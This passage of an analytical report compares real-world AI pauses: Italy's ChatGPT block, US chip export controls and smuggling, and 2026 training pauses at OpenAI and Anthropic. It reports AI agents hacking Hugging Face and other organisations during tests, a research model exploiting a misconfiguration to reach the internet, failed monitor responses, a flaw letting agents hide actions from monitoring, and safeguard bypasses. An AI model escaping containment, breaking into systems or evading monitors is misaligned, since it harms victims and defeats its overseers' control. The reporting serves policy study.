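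Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change in output in the larger sample. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 10% more likely to do some productive work in the first two business days after the block began, but this effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of these users' proposed changes. The result for acceptance held after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, but the evidence on quantity became weaker. More experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reports of bugs and requests for improvements). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newcomers had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

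Bonabi and colleagues found the reverse for beginners. Over the four weeks, productivity fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the shortest time on GitHub and did not change significantly for anyone else. Across all developers it fell by 6.4%, or around one and a half fewer contributions each. In a separate check of the first week alone, before many people were likely to have found a way round the block, productivity fell by 8.7% overall.

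They attribute the disagreement to the length of the studies, since software takes weeks to design, write and test, and a few days may be too short to show the effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because their estimate is larger for the first week than for the full month, and that week covers nearly the same days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall. The different measures of output probably account for some of the disagreement. A developer who saves three changes in a day instead of five has still done some work, so a yes-or-no measure shows no change where a count shows a large one. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report that counts gave them broadly similar results. The papers also used different comparison countries and drew the line between new and experienced users in different places.

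A fall of several per cent is more believable than one of 50%, because it comes from a larger sample, a broader measure and a longer period. It is still unclear whether beginners did more or less work without ChatGPT. The finding about quality may still be right, since beginners could have written less code while project owners accepted a larger share of it. If so, working without ChatGPT was in one respect the safer alternative, at least compared with using the early 2023 version.

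### How people got round it

The simplest way to evade the block was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian interest in VPNs, measured on a 100-point index of Google searches, rose by 52 points on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the quick recovery in releases to these workarounds, and the dip before it to the time people spent setting them up.

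Neither figure measures how many people reached ChatGPT. People search for VPNs for other reasons, and many employers forbid them on work computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note. If Bonabi and colleagues are right that productivity stayed lower for the whole month, many developers did not regain access in that time. Some people got around the block within days, but probably far from everyone did.

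Developers could also switch to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology but remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were also still accessible in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues date their European release to after the block, in July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. To test whether developers switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They treat these results as similar and conclude that few people switched, although the smaller fall in the first group is consistent with some switching.

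### A block on use and a halt to training

The block is a poor guide to what would happen if governments halted the training of new models. OpenAI could continue its research during the block, and people in other countries kept using ChatGPT and finding its faults. Four weeks without Italian users gave no competitor a meaningful chance to catch up. Anyone with a VPN could get around the block in minutes, whereas a company evading a ban on training would need a large supply of chips and electricity somewhere that inspectors could not reach. The authority could also list the changes it wanted and check whether OpenAI had made them, but nobody can yet write a comparable list for a model more capable than any that exists.

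Even for privacy, a block like this depended on the company wanting to return to Italy. In January 2025 the authority asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They first replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered this wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered to negotiate within days of the order against it. DeepSeek had also published its model's files for anyone to download, so people in Italy could run copies on their own computers without sending the company any data.

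## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls on AI chips to slow AI development in China. DeepSeek could refuse to deal with an Italian regulator, but it could not train its next model without chips, and the best ones come mainly from one American designer, Nvidia. Unlike Italy's block, the export controls contain no safety condition. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that they are aimed at China's military and at human rights abuses. A Chinese company therefore cannot get better chips by building a safer model. Any benefit to AI safety has to come indirectly, mainly through a longer American lead.

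### Four years of changing limits

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia complied by slowing the links on the A800 and H800, which it made for China. A year later the Commerce Department closed this loophole. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, it dropped the test of link speed and added a test of performance density, which is processing performance relative to the size of the chip. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small chips into the equivalent of a banned one. The strictest controls now applied to chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density was high enough. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip at the time, scores about 16,000.

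A limit like this is a performance standard that sets only a maximum, so a manufacturer can design chips that perform just under it. Nvidia did so again with the H20, which it began selling in China in 2024. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, and three months later it let them resume, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China's government then restricted H20 imports.

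In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push to make its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of reach. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap of half the quantity shipped to American customers. In *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, the Romanian news site Ziare.com reports that by May 2026 the administration had licensed the export of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Many never arrived, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped shipping H200s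 without giving a reason.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* describes its main terms. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts that limit at the computing power of about 750 H100s. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and repeals a worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 that no administration enforced.

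The US ban on selling Blackwell chips to China may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has raised the possibility of letting Chinese companies buy them in a few years, once newer chips have overtaken them.

### How Chinese companies got their computing power

After four years of controls, China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counted computing power rented abroad and estimated China's total at the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s, about an eighth of the world total. A second ChinaTalk analyst, without having seen the first figure, estimated 2.8 million from the workloads of Chinese AI services.

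Chinese companies bought part of this total before a rule changed. They could legally buy Nvidia's A100 for two years before the first controls, and they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the halt of April 2025. Import figures do not separate chips stockpiled ahead of an expected ban from chips bought for immediate use, so the amount of stockpiling is unclear. Buyers had some warning in 2023, when most of the new limits took effect a month after their announcement.

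Smuggling was a larger source. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips mentioned in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000. The plausible range for the combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators detect, for which Epoch AI used a central guess of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%.

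Chip smuggling into China grew when the US tightened its export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling in 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, and over $1 billion in chips reportedly entered China illegally in the three months when the H20 was off sale. Resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would have little reason to pay that premium if legal chips were plentiful, so it is good evidence that the controls caused a shortage.

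The US government had few people to stop chip smuggling. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that eight export-control officers covered the world in 2025, with only one for Southeast Asia. When an officer visited a warehouse there that December, staff allegedly showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

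Renting chips was less risky because it appeared to be legal. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries "for" a Chinese company, but it did not mention delivering the chips' computing power over the internet, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. The agency that writes these rules had advised that they did not cover such services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The agency now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited these services all along. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that in 2026 renting provided 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling 22%. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that the institute had expected renting to provide nearly a third by the end of 2027.

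The new rule may cut that share sharply. In Malaysia, a data-centre company that supplies Alibaba gave up a $49 million land deal a day after the rule took effect. But according to Mint, industry officials expect that some smaller operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. If they do, the rule will have reduced one source of leakage but increased another, as the H20 halt apparently did.

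### Chips made in China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that bans help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. He repeated this to Congress in December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Huang has a financial interest in the argument, but the mechanism he describes is ordinary induced innovation. Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI, so banning its chips left a large market for any company that could replace them.

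Chinese companies have not yet been able to fill that market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) attributes the gap to shortages of memory and of the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the best of these machines. The chip controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to want domestic chips, but the equipment controls limited the supply.

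Some of the demand for Chinese chips would have existed without American bans. China's government had long prioritized self-sufficiency in chips, and it held back imports of the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them, so lifting the controls did not give Nvidia its old market back. Huang's argument might have been stronger in 2022, before Beijing had seen how suddenly American supplies could stop.

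### What DeepSeek owes to the controls

The remaining response was to train good models with fewer operations. DeepSeek became the best-known example in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and was much cheaper to run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) concludes that scarce chips "likely incentivized" many of the methods that Chinese developers have since published.

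These developers faced other pressures besides scarce chips. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports the view that Chinese companies turned to efficiency because of export limits and less access to finance. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee on China, also points to the Chinese government's priorities, which favour using AI in industry over building the most powerful model.

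A comparison with American models suggests that DeepSeek would have become more efficient even without export controls. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4 two years earlier, and scored far higher. But OpenAI, which could buy as many chips as it could pay for, released an open model in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, that took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and scored almost the same as R1. Developers in both countries were learning to train models with less computation, and even companies with plenty of chips have reason to use them more efficiently.

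The controls more plausibly shaped the methods DeepSeek chose. It trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had given slower links between chips to satisfy the 2022 rule, and its engineers worked hard to reduce the traffic over those links. They would have had less reason to do this with H100s. They might also have used the same ideas to train a larger model, so the controls could have encouraged an efficient method and still left DeepSeek with a weaker model than it would otherwise have built.

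DeepSeek's later models are poor evidence of what a company can build when chips are scarce, because DeepSeek may have had banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that US officials have accused DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It also describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published files of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwells.

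### The gap in 2026

Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can access only through the developer. The strongest open models of 2026 are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests of general ability, and its *Open-weight models* also includes a cyber index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking skill.

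| Test | Open model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | The best available at each time | 4 on average |
| AISI's 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| The same tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI's four-month gap is between release dates. An American company that tests a model for half a year before selling it is further ahead than its release date suggests, and a Chinese company may also keep its best model private. Public test scores may overstate the ability of models trained with those tests in mind. Epoch AI also gives the average gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

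AISI's range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, better than it fits DeepSeek's model. In the simulated attacks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. The results do not show how Chinese models compare in other fields, such as biology or AI research.

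AISI's 2026 figures also may not describe the end of the year. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the 2026 figures made it look like open models were catching up rapidly. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out by February 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap is longer than AISI's shortest estimate, although the two use different tests. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart then found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the open models but trailed the best US models by a wide margin.

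### Did the controls buy time for safety?

These figures do not show the American lead growing under the controls. On Epoch AI's general index, open models trailed by an average of three months in an earlier edition and four in 2026, while the cyber gap measured by AISI shrank. The lead might have been shorter without the controls. The United States has received seven times as much computing power as China, and Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls, and nobody can observe how many fewer.

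How fast a rival could catch up matters more for a pause than the measured gap. A country with too few chips for its own research can be four months behind a leader that keeps moving and still need much longer to catch up after the leader stops. Gan's follower caught up much faster when it did its own research with as much computing power as the leader. Chip controls could therefore make a pause safer for the United States even if they never lengthened the measured lead. But the controls would have to stay in place for the whole pause, and the US government changed the rules on the H20, the H200 and rented computing four times in 19 months. A longer lead also helps safety only if American developers use it for safety work, which the controls do not require.

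The controls may have made Chinese laboratories more open. A developer with few chips struggles to serve millions of users, but if it publishes its model, customers can run it on their own machines. This would fit Hugging Face's view that scarcity encouraged methods which developers then shared, though newcomers also commonly publish models to win users from established rivals. Either way, the effect on safety would be mixed. AISI notes that outside researchers need a model's files for some kinds of safety work, but warns that users can remove an open model's safeguards.

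It is even harder to tell whether the controls changed how much safety work these laboratories do. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3 helped with hacking without refusing. These tests show that the safeguards were weak, but not whether a shortage of chips was the cause. A company short of computing power might cut safety research first, or it might have neglected safety however many chips it had. To find out, researchers would need to know how Chinese developers divided their computing power before and after the controls.

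### Whether restraint at home hands the lead to China

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that safety rules would let China win. This is true only if the rules would slow American developers noticeably, a small slowdown would be enough for the country to lose its lead, and losing the lead would be more dangerous than the harms the rules would prevent. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended partly as a way to stay ahead of China. The moratorium never became law.

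In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects each part of it. He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any lead to last, citing figures that show the gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that well-designed rules barely slow development and sometimes speed it up, because clear rules reduce companies' uncertainty about liability. He thinks a country that wins by dropping its safeguards ends up less secure, since its rivals soon have the same dangerous capabilities and nobody has kept the means of controlling them.

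The measurements from 2026 support Abiri on how quickly rivals match a particular model, but they fit less well with his conclusion that the lead itself is fleeting. Chinese models trailed American ones in every comparison above, from 2025 to late 2026, because American developers kept releasing stronger models as their rivals caught up with the old ones. The lead is short but has lasted, and it might not survive a pause of more than a few months by the leader. Advocates of racing can therefore accept Abiri's evidence and draw the opposite lesson, that a country only four months ahead has little time to spare.

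The deciding question is then how long a restriction delays a company, and Abiri's evidence on this is weaker. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, including a review that found small effects on competitiveness. These findings may apply to rules that require companies to report accidents, test models before release or pay for damage, but not to a halt in training, because a company loses up to six months of training in a six-month halt by definition. Abiri's case for regulation is more persuasive for reporting, testing and liability rules than for a long pause by one country.

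Chip policy also weakens the claim that the United States must give up safety rules to stay ahead, because withholding chips slows China without removing any US safeguards. The Trump administration licensed nearly 900,000 H200 chips for Chinese companies in six months. The H200 has about the same processing score as the H100, so if all of those chips had arrived, they would have provided more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

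## The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their frontier training in 2026, though no law required it. The companies chose what to stop and when to resume, so their pauses are weak evidence of how a regulator could enforce a halt. They are still the closest evidence of what developers would do during one, because they interrupted training itself. Italy only stopped people from using a finished product, and the American chip controls only limit an input.

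OpenAI's pauses began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of hacking skill. Anthropic's began after it found that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Most of the halts applied to either pretraining, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results.

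| Company | What stopped | Start | Reported end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Summer | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some training environments, and work on new product features | Summer | Teams returned as they met security criteria |
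| OpenAI | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Before 30 November | None reported |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Announced 30 November | 14 days for each model |

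### OpenAI's summer pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It then reviewed the affected work in parts and let each resume once it seemed safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI said elsewhere that the pause "did not halt all research". Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing while the largest run stayed on hold.

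Engineers used the time to cut risky work off from the internet and from other internal systems, and to remove shared services that an intruder might exploit. Before the attack, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous and left some tool-using runs unmonitored. Automated monitors now check all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

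Little of this required new research. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it already used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The pause therefore helped OpenAI bring its laboratory closer to the standard of its public products, much as Italy's block had made it adopt known privacy tools sooner.

The halt apparently interrupted safety research too. OpenAI wrote in August that many of the paused jobs could not restart until it had moved them to more secure computers, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. A legal pause that exempts safety research could still delay it, because alignment experiments on a dangerous model also need secure computers.

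While this work was going on, OpenAI found another reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its own safety rules, first published in 2023, then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, so this was not a government order either. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level but judged the new safeguards good enough for release.

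OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with the usual safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

These are the company's own tests, and they compare two different models rather than one model before and after a pause. OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so the two weeks can explain only part of the difference. The improvement also may not have lasted into the next version. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after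 its researchers raised safety concerns, including unauthorised behaviour.

### The September pause

OpenAI had to stop training again 23 days after restarting its largest run. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access and then sent questions to an outside chatbot.

The incident almost certainly happened on 20 September, although NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) takes the 20 September date from OpenAI's incident report. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, wrote on 26 September that the escape had happened the previous weekend, and 20 September was a Sunday. According to ANI, OpenAI also said that it resumed training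 on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means the pause began on 20 September.

OpenAI probably did not stop everything for the full 11 days. It first halted only the run in which the incident occurred, and later extended the halt to all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to Friday 25 September. If the wider halt began that day, it lasted about six days.

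The incident was an early test of the summer's upgrades, which Kahn reports proved insufficient. The monitors raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for that decision in the most serious cases. The company abandoned the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

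OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, and some agents reached the live internet. Engineers patched the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and barred internet access during frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions, so the pause also benefited other organisations.

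OpenAI used AI agents to find the flaws, so it could not have done this work under a total ban on using frontier models. A legal pause that stopped all use of the most capable models would likewise remove one of the better tools for finding weaknesses in the systems that contain them.

OpenAI decided by itself when the repairs were good enough. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. On 22 October two outside groups, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every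 weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. The models were running without their normal safeguards against hacking because the company was testing their abilities. Anthropic then paused some AI training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave its pretraining researchers similar tasks. Product teams stopped developing new features. The reassignments had no fixed end date, and each team could return to its old job only after meeting security criteria that Anthropic had set itself.

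Amodei announced the larger delay on 30 November, in the essay where he rejected a complete pause. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the company's safety progress was still unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that they set up restricted computer clusters that make it harder for thieves to copy a model, began replacing outside software with in-house programs, and worked on the training data and tasks that shape a model's behaviour. Before adopting a new training method, Anthropic also started to check whether it would make its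 models harder to monitor.

Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't judge from that number how much safer the company became, because it doesn't separate trivial mistakes from serious ones. Amodei said other companies were finding problems on a similar scale when they searched with AI, so Anthropic might have found many of the issues without the delay. The delay more plausibly sped up the repairs, which needed engineers who would otherwise have been preparing the next model.

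Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future models. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a legal rule, but he argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. He said Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Whether 14 days is useful depends on how long it takes to find a dangerous fault in a new model, and some faults could take longer to appear.

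Anthropic received more outside scrutiny than it had in the summer, but this scrutiny addressed a different question. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they thought AI assistance was much of the reason. This finding supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but it doesn't verify the security repairs. Nobody can yet test whether the delay made the next model safer, because Anthropic hasn't trained it.

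### Rivals, investors and a weakened promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it loosened the promise, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, the company explained that government policy had come to favour competitiveness and economic growth over safety. This is the problem in Han and colleagues' model, where a careful developer loses the race to a careless one unless a rule binds both. Anthropic later called for a way to pause collectively, and acknowledged that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because a company that kept going could take the lead.

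The pauses that followed were short enough to limit this danger. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that even six weeks is "substantial", because the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is roughly a third of the gap with China on Epoch AI's general index, which was about four months. Anthropic might lose less than that because its other research continued, but repeating the delay many times would risk its position.

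OpenAI's rivals did not pause when it did. Anthropic kept releasing models in the second half of the year, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chinese developers also continued, but they were still at least six months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, so OpenAI's pauses did not visibly help them catch up. But the index would probably not show the effect of a two-week pause, because months can pass between a model's training run and its release.

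In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the companies did not stop together. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training during the summer in response to their own incidents, and Amodei described Anthropic's November measures as unilateral. Google and Meta also had reason to examine their testing, since KTVU lists break-ins by their models in the same year. None of the companies could count on the US government to hold back its competitors, because President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

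Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay. The company had listed them on 19 November at $83 each, and they had fallen below that price the week before the announcement. On 30 November they rose 15.9%, to $106.45. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported a gain of only about 8% in early trading. The rise is poor evidence that investors approved of the delay, because one day's price also reflects other news, and the shares had moved sharply ever since the listing. But if shareholders had expected the six-week delay to make Anthropic lose its place among the leaders, that should have pushed the price down. OpenAI had no listed shares when it paused, so there is no similar measure of its investors' reaction.

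### The government order against Claude Fable 5

A government imposed one halt in 2026, on the use of two finished models rather than on training. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of trusted partners, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US Commerce Department put both under export controls. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, needed a licence to use them. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

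The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the order withdrew a useful product while leaving the ability the government feared available from Anthropic's competitors. aicentral says in *Reauthorized* that this argument persuaded the Commerce Department. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back more gradually, starting with American organisations that the government had approved on 26 June.

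Before the product returned, Anthropic added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. By the company's figures, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The gain in safety was probably small. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, and the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

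The agreements that came out of the dispute may be more useful than the classifier. Companies and officials had no common way to judge how serious a failed safeguard was, so they had not agreed when the government should step in. Anthropic began drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each failure by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models to test the safeguards before release.

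Within two weeks of blocking ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority had told OpenAI what it must change. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the department's concern, so Anthropic had to find out what the problem was before it could address it. The Trump administration was in a separate conflict with the company. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge blocked the label, ruling that it served to punish the company for refusing contract terms. That conflict makes the June order a doubtful example of a government acting purely for safety, though it doesn't prove that the order was also meant to punish Anthropic.

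### Safety or good business

A sceptic might say the companies' own pauses were also good business. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat", and observed that commercial rivals rarely hold back. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for market dominance before selling shares to the public. Anthropic confidentially filed its first listing documents on 1 June, so its summer pause and Amodei's September essay both came while it was preparing to raise money, which a reputation for caution could have made easier.

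The timing of the November delay makes it harder to explain as an attempt to impress investors. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the listing, when it had already raised $81 billion. It may have decided earlier, since it had planned to begin pretraining in November, but if it wanted to impress investors, it would presumably have announced the delay before they bought shares.

The pauses also set both companies back, though neither has published a total cost. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Its monitors need about 20% as much computing power as the models they watch, and this need continues after training resumes. Anthropic gave up product features during the summer, and Amodei called the later setbacks "costly delays". These descriptions come from the companies, which benefit from appearing to make sacrifices, but transferring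 staff and delaying models are real losses in an industry where rivals are only months apart.

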